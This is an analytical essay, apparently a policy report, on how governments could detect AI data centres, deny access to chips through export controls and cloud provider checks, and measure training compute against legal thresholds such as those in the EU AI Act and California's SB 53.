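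When Epoch AI doesn't know how many chips a site has, it estimates the number by dividing the site's IT power by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment should need. This requires knowing the type of chip, which Epoch usually infers from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much depends on that inference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists it at 170 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, on the assumption that it uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. Colossus 2 has far more computing capacity per megawatt. An analyst who applied Colossus 2's ratio to Horinger would estimate about 200,000 H100 equivalents, roughly two and a half times the true figure if Epoch AI is right about the chips. The error would come from the assumed ratio, so measuring the electricity more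 accurately would not correct it.

Pilz and colleagues have a similar difficulty in reverse. They estimate a system's power from its chips, multiplying the number of chips by their rated power and then by factors for other equipment and cooling. Their estimates have a correlation of 0.97 with the figures that owners report, but correlation only measures whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It would be just as high if every estimate were double the reported value.

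An authority can also start with the sellers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. They expect further work could identify the owners of many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the hardware that could be in a secret cluster, but it would be enough for one of the largest data centres in the world. Even if the authority knows who owns a chip, it may not know which building the chip is in.

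### Working out what the chips are doing

An authority that has found a data centre and counted its chips still doesn't know whether the owner is training a new model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Scher and Thiergart (2025) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, though infrared images may show that a data centre is running, since its temperature stays about the same all day. Epoch AI often can't tell who is using a site, because AI companies rent computing under deals whose details are secret.

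Electricity use gives better clues when it is measured closely. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results, and calculate again. Each cycle takes about a second, and power consumption rises and falls with it. Chips that serve customers have no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the work varies.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip as it trained or ran 17 language models and performed 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for previously unseen models. This is good evidence that the activities have different signatures, but it comes from one chip, and the method requires physical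 access to the hardware.

A meter on the power supply of a whole building would be far more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows the training rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an authority judged every five-minute reading separately, it would get about three false alarms a day at a site where no training was happening. Combining a day's readings allows a much stricter standard, and Kimpson and colleagues also report results at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

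However, their data came from a simulation, and no one has yet shown that the method works at a real data centre. The method also detects the rhythm rather than the training itself, so other work with a similar cycle triggers it. Both teams also tested cases where operators try to disguise training. Disguise made detection harder, but it generally slowed the training or required more compute.

Even a perfect detector would show only whether a site is training models. This could expose training at a site whose owner had declared none. At a site that openly trains models, the authority would want to know which model the developer is training, how many operations the training has used and whether the developer has done the required safety tests. Power readings might help to check the number of operations, but the authority needs the developer's records for the rest.

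The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can now improve results by spending more compute when a model is in use, and that adapting an existing model has become more powerful. If meter readings for training and inference become too similar, the authority can no longer use them to tell which is taking place. Regulators who monitor only training will also miss any large gain in capability that comes from heavy use.

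### Mixed, hidden and scattered computers

A regulator that detects a general-purpose data centre learns little about AI, because most data centres do a mixture of AI and other work. Sastry and colleagues recognise that an authority would therefore need owners to monitor their computers and separate the AI work from the rest. Cryptocurrency mines can also be confused with AI data centres, because they too use electricity at a steady rate around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency-mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

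Sastry and colleagues also concede that owners could put data centres underground or inside other industrial buildings, though nobody had shown this was possible for an AI supercomputer when they wrote. Scher and Thiergart reply that governments already have methods for detecting underground construction. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining images with inspections and suppliers' records, since a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. They think a well-hidden site with strict security would be hard to find with these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise cannot rule out secret sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think sites at the upper end of that range would be hard to conceal.

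Everyone may know where a military site is, but the government that owns it can keep inspectors out. Arms-control treaties have dealt with this partly by having each side promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of observation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) borrows such a clause for its draft treaty on AI. It also points out that governments have helped nuclear inspectors by supplying intelligence, for example about Iran's undeclared enrichment of uranium. This precedent is more encouraging for finding secret sites than for monitoring workloads, because satellites cannot show what a military data centre is computing.

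Inference is the hardest case to detect, because a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips. Four of Nvidia's 8-chip systems draw about 41 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses draw more than that. A popular chatbot still needs thousands of chips in large data centres, and Sastry and colleagues think compute governance could at least reveal who has the most capacity to run models.

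Training spread over several sites also weakens detectability, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*.

### Privacy and trade secrets

An authority that can see more of what chips are doing will also see information it has no need for. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar physical signals to recover models' designs and weights and to reconstruct users' text. A probe that an inspector installs to detect training could therefore help a thief steal the model. Besides the threat to privacy, Sastry and colleagues worry about leaks of commercial and strategic information. The same risks arise when cloud providers check their customers or when manufacturers build monitoring into chips.

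They reply that governments should monitor only industrial-scale AI compute and use methods that disclose as little as possible. For instance, a developer might use cryptography to prove how it had trained a model without handing over the model or the data. Koopmanschap and Barten list several proposals of this kind, but researchers have not finished developing them.

The size limit works well for hobbyists and most university laboratories. It does less for a small company that rents a few chips in a large data centre, unless the rule is based on each customer's use rather than the size of the building. It does not help the largest AI developers, which have the most valuable secrets and are the companies the monitoring is for, so they would have to rely entirely on minimal disclosure.

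It is difficult to monitor a data centre without either trusting its operator or revealing more than necessary. Chips can already report their own power use, temperature and speed, and Gargiulo and Kulp consider these readings compatible with privacy. But the operator controls the reporting software and could falsify the readings. Readings from an inspector's own probe are harder to falsify, but the probe needs access to the hardware and picks up much more detail. A meter for the whole building looks like the best compromise, because the operator would not control it and it should reveal far less about any one customer. It still needs to be tested on a real data centre.

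## Excludability: can access be denied?

After an authority finds a cluster, it may want to stop someone from using it. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on excludability because chips are physical goods, and whoever possesses them can easily keep other people away from them. A company can do this with chips in its own building, but a government seldom possesses the chips it wants to regulate, so it has to work through those who do.

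### Excludability and rivalry

Both terms come from the economics of public goods. In a 1954 paper, the American economist Paul Samuelson distinguished goods that people divide among themselves from goods that they consume in common. If a bakery makes 100 loaves, its customers can take home at most 100 in total. When a city lights a street, one person's use of the light leaves no less for anyone else. Economists now call the loaves rival and the street lighting non-rival.

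Later economists added excludability, which is whether somebody can, at a reasonable cost, keep others from using a good. The two properties vary independently, so there are four combinations.

| Kind of good | Excludable? | Rival? | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A loaf of bread | An AI chip |
| Club good | Yes | No | Subscription television | A company's secret training method |
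| Common-pool resource | Hardly | Yes | Fish in the open sea | The server capacity of an open website |
| Public good | Hardly | No | Street lighting | A published research paper |

The website is in the table because AI companies use programs to copy its pages for training data. These programs slow the site for other visitors, and the owner can't easily block them while keeping the site open to the public. Goods can also change category. Anyone with an aerial could watch early television, but encryption later let broadcasters sell channels by subscription.

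An AI chip is excludable because whoever holds it can lock it away, refuse network connections or turn it off. It is rival because it can perform only so many operations per second. A thousand chips running for an hour supply 1,000 chip-hours, which all users must share. A published paper has neither property. Once someone has downloaded it, further copies cost almost nothing, and removing the original from its website does not delete them.

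Sastry and colleagues give more space to excludability, but rivalry also helps regulators because it limits the damage when exclusion fails. One leaked file can supply everybody, but a smuggled chip provides only one chip's worth of computing, and a buyer who wants 10,000 still needs another 9,999. A control on chips can therefore let a few through and still prevent very large training runs.

### Buying, using and renting

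In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) call compute excludable because chips can be given to or taken away from specific actors and uses. This covers three powers: a government might stop someone from buying a chip, using a chip they already hold, or renting someone else's.

A restriction on sales controls only who can buy an input, so people who can't buy it may still be able to use it remotely. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but its export-control agency had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that the export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that American controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers even where shipping them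 the chips would have required a licence. This remained the case for four years, until the November 2026 rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster considers the new rule's assertions about the legality of some earlier deals contestable.

The power to control how chips are used is the hardest to obtain. A government can order a company on its own territory to stop using its chips, and can seize them if the company refuses, but it can do neither in another country. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield suggest that manufacturers could make chips with fast connections to only a small number of other chips, so that a foreign buyer could not combine thousands of them for a large training run. No such chips existed when they wrote in March 2024. They also describe a scheme they consider more speculative, in which several parties would share a cryptographic "start switch" for risky training runs, much as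 some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. Manufacturers would probably have to build either mechanism into chips before selling them, so neither would restrict the chips already in use.

### From a physical object to control

The argument that compute is excludable because it is physical has more steps than it first appears to:

1. A chip is a physical object that nobody can copy like a file.
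2. Whoever possesses a chip can keep other people from using it.
3. Anyone who wants to run a computation must therefore possess chips or get permission from somebody who does.
4. The authority can decide who possesses chips.
5. The authority can get possessors to turn away the customers it wants to exclude.
6. The authority can keep possessors from using their own chips in ways it forbids.
7. The authority can therefore deny compute to anyone it chooses.

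The first three steps follow from the nature of chips and hold in any country. Hackers are a partial exception, since they use chips without permission. Sastry and colleagues reply that the owner can expel intruders after detecting them, for instance through unexpected energy use. This is reasonable for a large AI workload, which would noticeably raise the electricity bill.

From the fourth step on, the argument holds only if others cooperate with the authority. The authority can decide who possesses chips only if the manufacturers obey it and, because owners can resell chips, every later owner does too. To exclude a customer from rented chips, it needs a provider that is willing to give up the revenue and able to recognise the customer. The sixth step requires the most cooperation, because the possessor must act against its own plans. The authority can do without that cooperation only if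 it can seize the chips or if the manufacturer has built in a limit that the owner can't remove.

Because chips are physical objects, whoever holds them can keep others from using them, but this gives the holder no reason to do so on a government's behalf. A "high" excludability rating seems right for keeping a newcomer from buying thousands of new chips, since a few companies supply them, but it is too generous for chips that an uncooperative owner abroad already has.

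### What changes when people rent

Most AI developers rent at least some of their computing power. Renting makes exclusion harder because customers can use chips abroad remotely, leaving no shipment for customs officers to stop. But it also makes exclusion easier because a cloud provider can end a customer's access at any time, whereas a seller can't take back a chip it has sold.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers are a more precise instrument than export controls. They want providers to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, as banks do when they keep records and check identities to prevent money laundering, and as airlines do when they refuse to let certain passengers board. There are also far fewer companies with enough chips for frontier AI than there are banks.

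Heim and colleagues proposed that providers secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers tell them and help to enforce rules. They also assessed how technically feasible these four tasks were in 2024, and found that feasibility differed considerably between them.

Security means using guards, locks and firewalls to keep intruders away from the chips and the models stored alongside them. Heim and colleagues think a careful provider and customer can together stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. They want stricter standards for data centres that handle frontier models.

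Record keeping is the easiest part because, to bill customers, providers already record which hardware each one rents and for how long. Customers would find these records very difficult to falsify. Providers could keep the details and give them to the government only when the law required it, such as during an investigation after an accident.

Companies that rent out chips can probably verify who a large customer is, although customers can fake names, payment details and internet addresses. For the few customers who rent enough to train a frontier model, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on who ultimately owns a company.

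Providers can also check roughly what a customer is doing, using the measurements they collect to keep their machines running. Using records of more than 3,000 workloads, researchers trained software that identified which of ten kinds of model an AI workload came from with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may still be too high if a provider reports each suspicious case to a regulator, and that real customers' workloads will vary more than the researchers' did. Without looking at a customer's code and data, a provider can't yet check which data the customer used or whether the customer ran a required safety test.

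Providers can easily enforce a rule by closing an account, which they already do. Blocking one dangerous model while leaving the customer's other work running is much harder, because the provider would have to tell the customer's models apart.

A rule about large training runs could combine these roles. Before allocating the chips, the provider would ask for proof that the developer had notified the government. During the run, the provider would compare the developer's use of the chips with what the developer had declared, and contact the regulator only if the two didn't match.

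A developer could try to avoid this by training part of a model with one provider and part with another, so that neither sees a run large enough to report. Some bank customers split large transfers into small ones for the same reason. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track how fast a customer is computing as well as the running total, since even part of a frontier training run needs an exceptional number of chips at once. They also suggest that providers share some information with one another.

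Customers could also move to a country with no such rules. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" of countries that would sell the best chips only to places that adopt the same oversight. The club would use its power over sales to gain power over rentals, which seems to be the most promising way to reach providers abroad. It would work only while club members made chips that others couldn't replace, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that it could seriously harm the American chip industry.

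### Know-your-customer rules in the United States

"Know your customer" (KYC) rules require a company to establish who its customers are. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed such a rule for cloud computing. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), American providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers before opening an account, collecting their addresses, payment details and internet addresses. They would also have had to identify each customer's "beneficial owners", the individuals who substantially control the customer or own at least 25% of it. Foreign companies that resell American cloud capacity would have needed similar procedures. The proposal would also have required reports on large training runs.

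Heim and colleagues wanted to check only customers who use enough compute for frontier AI. The government's proposal covered foreign customers of every size, and the industry objected. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), a trade group, joined other associations in asking the Commerce Department to reconsider. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, doubted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that identity checks would stop a group like Volt Typhoon, Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used valid accounts and gone undiscovered for a long time. That is a good objection to the rule as a defence against hacking. It is weaker against checks on large AI customers, because whoever paid the bill would soon notice a thief running thousands of chips on their account.

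The consultation closed in April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker lists no later step (*User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, 2024). President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, 2026).

The government also tried to influence providers by offering them more chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped most countries' imports of AI chips. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that providers could have raised the cap by meeting security standards and agreeing to strict reporting. The government never enforced this rule either.

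In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security brought back customer checks in a rule under which it reviews applications to export certain AI chips to China and Macau case by case. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that an applicant must describe the recipient's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and show that no military user or other barred party will get remote access to the chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the recipient must vet its own customers, including those who only rent capacity.

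The American government is thus relying on a company in China to turn away customers connected with the Chinese military. A 2017 Chinese law, which Heim and colleagues mention in another context, requires the country's citizens and companies to assist its intelligence services when told to. The importer has some reason to turn away military-linked customers if it wants more licences, but American officials will find it hard to check whether it does.

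In Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 to stop adversaries from "renting what they can't buy", in Gottheimer's words. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. This might help providers that already want to cooperate, but a provider that would rather keep the customer could stay silent.

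### Four difficult cases

If a foreign company bought 1,000 H100s before any rule restricted them, a later rule on sales cannot take them back, and the American government cannot seize them. It can, however, threaten to withhold the company's next chips. The November 2026 rule does this to data centres that already served Chinese companies on a large scale. They must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule. Such a threat should work on a company that plans to expand, but it will do little to one that already has all the chips it needs or can buy them elsewhere. The problem shrinks over time, though, because old chips become a smaller part of the world's computing power as manufacturers produce faster ones.

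If the company sells the chips to a buyer in a third country, the power to exclude passes to the buyer. American law also covers re-exports, so the seller may need a licence, but enforcement requires someone to detect the sale and be able to punish it. A registry of all advanced chip transfers, which Heim and colleagues support, would help detect such sales. Rivalry also helps a little, since a company that sells a chip can no longer use it or sell it again.

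A cloud provider may be willing to exclude someone and still fail because it doesn't know who the customer is. If a Singaporean company with a parent in Beijing rents 5,000 chips, a provider that checks only the customer's address will see a Singaporean business. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required the provider to look for beneficial owners, but an investor with less than 25% would have counted only if they exercised substantial control, so five investors with 20% each might all have been missed. The November 2026 rule instead applies a test based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, which covers the Singapore example. A formally independent company that rents chips on behalf of somebody else would be much harder to identify.

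In the Singapore example, the provider and its customer are separate companies, but Google trains its own models in data centres it owns. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to this internal use, so that a company could not escape them by declaring that it has no customers, though the company would still be checking itself. They see a similar problem in close partnerships, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon when the paper was written, because both partners profit from rapid progress and have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They recommend outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme, and possibly using competition law to limit the closest partnerships. A government can still order a company like Google to stop a training run on its territory, and can have the power cut off if the company refuses. It would have to rely on its own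 inspectors, courts and police, because no intermediary could refuse access on its behalf.

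## Quantifiability: can the input be measured in a rule?

A rule that covers large clusters or large training runs has to define "large" in a way officials can check. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on quantifiability because anyone can count chips and look up their specifications. That rating concerns hardware, but most laws that mention compute count the operations that went into a single model, which is harder to establish.

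Pistillo and colleagues compare the number of operations in a training run to the distance a car has travelled. A regulator can read the car's top speed in the brochure, but working out the distance requires knowing how long the car drove and how fast it actually went.

### Measuring hardware

At least four specifications determine how useful an AI chip is: how many operations it can perform per second, how much of a model fits in its memory (memory capacity), how fast it can fetch numbers from that memory (memory bandwidth), and how fast it can exchange results with other chips (interconnect bandwidth). Training a large model requires fast arithmetic and fast connections. During inference, when the model writes an answer one word at a time, the chip often spends much of its time idle while numbers are fetched from memory. A chip can therefore be mediocre for training and very good for inference,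 and a rule that ranks chips by a single number will reflect their usefulness for one of these jobs better than for the other.

Even a chip's operations per second depend on the type of calculation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice these figures for calculations in which half the numbers are zero, a shortcut that developers rarely use in training.

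The US executive order of October 2023 required reporting for large clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, but didn't specify the precision. Reaching that threshold takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,500 at 8 bits, so an owner of 75,000 H100s could have read the rule as covering their cluster or not.

American chip controls avoid the problem because total processing performance accounts for bit length. The H100's score is a little over 15,800 at either 16 bits (990 × 16) or 8 bits (1,979 × 8).

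### Counting the operations in a training run

There are two common ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Suppose a developer has 20,000 H100s, each with a 16-bit peak of 990 trillion operations per second, and achieves 30% of that. Together they perform about 5.9 × 10^18 operations per second, so they need about 195 days to reach 10^26 operations. Training in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would take about 97 days.

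An inspector who knows the number of chips and the dates, but not the numerical precision, can easily misestimate training compute by a factor of two. After 100 days, this cluster would have performed 5.1 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits, which is below a 10^26 threshold, or 1.03 × 10^26 at 8 bits, which is above it. The chip controls adjust for bit length, but none of the training thresholds now in law does, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

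The other method starts from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable values in the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, close to the usual figure for that model.

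Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters, used 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the smaller parameter count, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. An official who used the larger count by mistake would get 6 × 10^25, well above the European threshold of 10^25.

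DeepSeek also reported using about 2.7 million chip-hours for the main training run, so the two methods can be compared. At full 16-bit speed, its chips could have performed about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time. The model-based estimate is about 35% of this, which is a believable utilisation rate.

A regulator could use the same comparison to check a developer's honesty, setting the cloud provider's billing records against the parameters and tokens the developer declares. If the developer with 20,000 H100s had used them for 195 days and declared only 4 × 10^25 operations, the implied utilisation would be 12%, low enough to justify questions. It would not prove under-reporting, since the chips might have been idle or busy with experiments. But the provider could supply its records without seeing the model or the data, which is why Heim and Koessler consider training compute easy for outsiders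 to verify.

Outsiders without those records estimate training compute less accurately. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that public estimates of its Claude models' training compute had typically been too high (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Training compute is thus easy for the developer to measure, fairly easy for a regulator that can demand records, and hard for everyone else.

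Money would be a less reliable unit because cost estimates vary far more than counts of operations. The inputs in a footnote on cost by Sastry and colleagues imply about $100 million for 2 × 10^25 operations and about $520 million for 10^26. Heim and Koessler put 10^26 at $70 million, assuming that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. At that price, $70 million buys 39 million chip-hours, so each chip would have to average 714 trillion operations per second. That is 72% of the 16-bit peak, an unusually high rate for a training run, or a more ordinary 36% of the 8-bit peak. The $520 million estimate is equivalent to paying about $5.50 an hour for an H100 that runs at 30% of its 16-bit peak.

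This sevenfold gap could have determined whether California's SB 1047 covered a model. The safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. A model just above 10^26 operations would have been exempt at the lower estimate and covered at the higher one.

### Training compute against other measures

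Regulators could base a threshold on something other than training compute. Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible metrics, including these seven:

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high |
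| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium |

They describe the ratings as a first pass, and like the ratings of the four criteria, these are the judgement of people who already favoured compute. Still, the table rates training compute only "medium" for its correlation with risk, below four of the other six metrics. Compute comes out ahead overall because it is easy to measure, hard to cheat on, and possible for a developer to estimate before training starts. Using less compute with the same algorithms produces a weaker model, whereas a company can deliberately make a model do badly on a test.

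Parameters are easy to count, but a developer can remove many of them after training without making the model much less capable. A small, carefully chosen dataset can be more useful than a large, messy one, and nobody has a standard measure of data quality.

Effective compute is meant to account for better algorithms. It is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. If a new technique lets a developer reach the same performance with a quarter of the compute, a run of 10^25 operations counts as 4 × 10^25. The figure depends on which performance test the regulator picks, and publishing it could reveal a company's technical progress to competitors. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now.

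Risk estimates come closest to measuring what regulators care about. But they require experts to imagine how a new technology might cause harm, with little history to guide them, and the experts may miss important scenarios. Making these estimates for every model is too much work just to find out which ones need attention. Other fields of law use crude first filters for the same reason. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

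Loss is the most serious alternative to compute. It measures how badly a model predicts text, and Heim and Koessler rate it as hard to circumvent as compute and more closely related to risk. They mark it down because nobody can measure it before training and outsiders find it harder to verify. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and proposed that each laboratory adopt limits based partly on loss. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

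Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, but also listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Such a limit would use the loss after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code, does not affect that number, so two models with the same pretraining loss can have very different abilities. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for their results to be comparable.

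### The thresholds in law

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that countries and US states still disagree about definitions and scope. Their thresholds, for example, differ both in the number and in what counts towards it.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training; no detail on later stages | Revoked in January 2025 |
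| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Pretraining, synthetic data and fine-tuning before release | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million; for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 and $10 million | Training and fine-tuning separately | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The original run and the developer's later training | In force |

Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model* that New York has also chosen 10^26. The European figure is ten times lower because the EU wanted to include the most capable models already on the market. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, no company had officially reported a model above 10^26, so the American order was aimed at future models.

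The order's biological threshold, 10^23 operations, was a thousand times lower than its general one. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that much compute cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Heim and Koessler were unsure that such a threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and researchers knew much less about how these tools' abilities grow with compute.

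SB 53 adds a test of company size. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill in response to objections, excluding models below the compute threshold and raising the annual revenue that makes a company a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million. The text of the act, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, places the heaviest duties on those large developers. Revenue is easy to audit but doesn't measure anything about the model itself, so a small company avoids those duties even if it trains a dangerous model.

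The laws also differ in which operations count. The American order and SB 53 cover "integer or floating-point" operations, which use two ways of representing numbers. The EU's article mentions only floating-point operations, so read literally, it would miss a model trained entirely with integers. Nearly all developers train with floating-point numbers, so this is more a drafting flaw than a loophole, but Heim and Koessler suggest that lawmakers write just "operations".

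### Fine-tuning and other later training

A model's measured training compute depends on which stages a rule counts. Developers usually pretrain a model, then fine-tune it on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning. They may also use an existing model to write training material for the new one, known as synthetic data. Suppose pretraining takes 7 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together take 2 × 10^25, and producing synthetic data takes another 2 × 10^25. The total is 7 × 10^25 if only pretraining counts, 9 × 10^25 on a plain reading of SB 53, and 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU's method. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore cover this model only if lawmakers used the EU's method.

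Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is about pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model), and that counting it would force developers to recalculate after every small change. The 1% figure is out of date, because developers of recent models use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. Leaving it out would now ignore a stage that makes models much more capable. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

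Their practical objection is stronger, especially for companies that adapt other developers' models. If every adaptation had to count the original model's training compute, thousands of small businesses could become providers of high-risk models. SB 1047 addressed this by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning. SB 53 counts the compute for the original training run together with the compute for any later changes the developer makes, which could be read to cover a start-up that slightly modifies a very large open model. Under that reading, the start-up would avoid the heaviest duties only because its revenue is low.

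Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. Most fine-tuning uses far less.

The guidelines follow a recital of the AI Act in counting the compute used for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward the total. Providers may estimate the total from the hardware or from the model, using formulas like the two above, and should aim to be within 30% of the correct figure. That margin seems sensible because it is much smaller than the factor-of-two error that comes from mistaking the precision, but much larger than the errors a careful developer would make with its own records.

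### Chips redesigned to fit the rule

Hardware limits have been tested for longer than training thresholds, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just below them. The American rules of October 2022 covered a chip only if its total processing performance was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 scored 4,992 and met the 600-gigabyte limit exactly. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but connections of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a version of the much faster H100 with a similarly reduced connection speed.

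The officials had measured both properties correctly, but slower connections between chips were a smaller handicap than they had assumed. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and wrote software to make better use of the connections.

In October 2023 the government dropped the connection limit, so that a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to trigger controls. It also added performance density, which divides the score by the chip's area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips that each fell below the limit. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which lighter controls could begin to apply.

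The H20 had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, which made it a poor chip for training. But its memory bandwidth was 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, which made it good for inference, the work of answering users' questions. The 2023 rule limited training much better than the one before it, but it did not cover memory bandwidth, the specification that mattered most for inference. The government began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, citing memory and connection bandwidth. Its January 2026 rule on chip exports to China uses both total processing performance and memory bandwidth to decide which chips qualify for case-by-case review.

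Each revision brought the rule closer to what officials wanted to restrict, but took between nine months and a year and a half. A company can design around a published limit, and if the limit is precise, its engineers know exactly how much they have to remove. A vaguer limit would be harder to design around, but it would also leave honest exporters unsure what it covers, which is why Wassenaar's officials ask for a clear and objective specification.

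### When a precise number is the wrong number

Training thresholds are harder to avoid through redesign, because a developer that cuts its compute usually gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler also argue that the exact counting method is not critical. Frontier training compute had been growing about fourfold each year, so a twofold error equals only six months of growth. This argument works as long as new models far exceed the threshold, but it fails for models near it, where a developer could choose whichever method gives the lower total.

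Many of the best models may now fall below the threshold. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification from Anthropic that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Another user pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Even so, a California regulator could count the operations perfectly and still find that a model at the frontier does not meet SB 53's definition of a "frontier model". How well training compute tracks capability and risk is a separate question from how well it can be counted.

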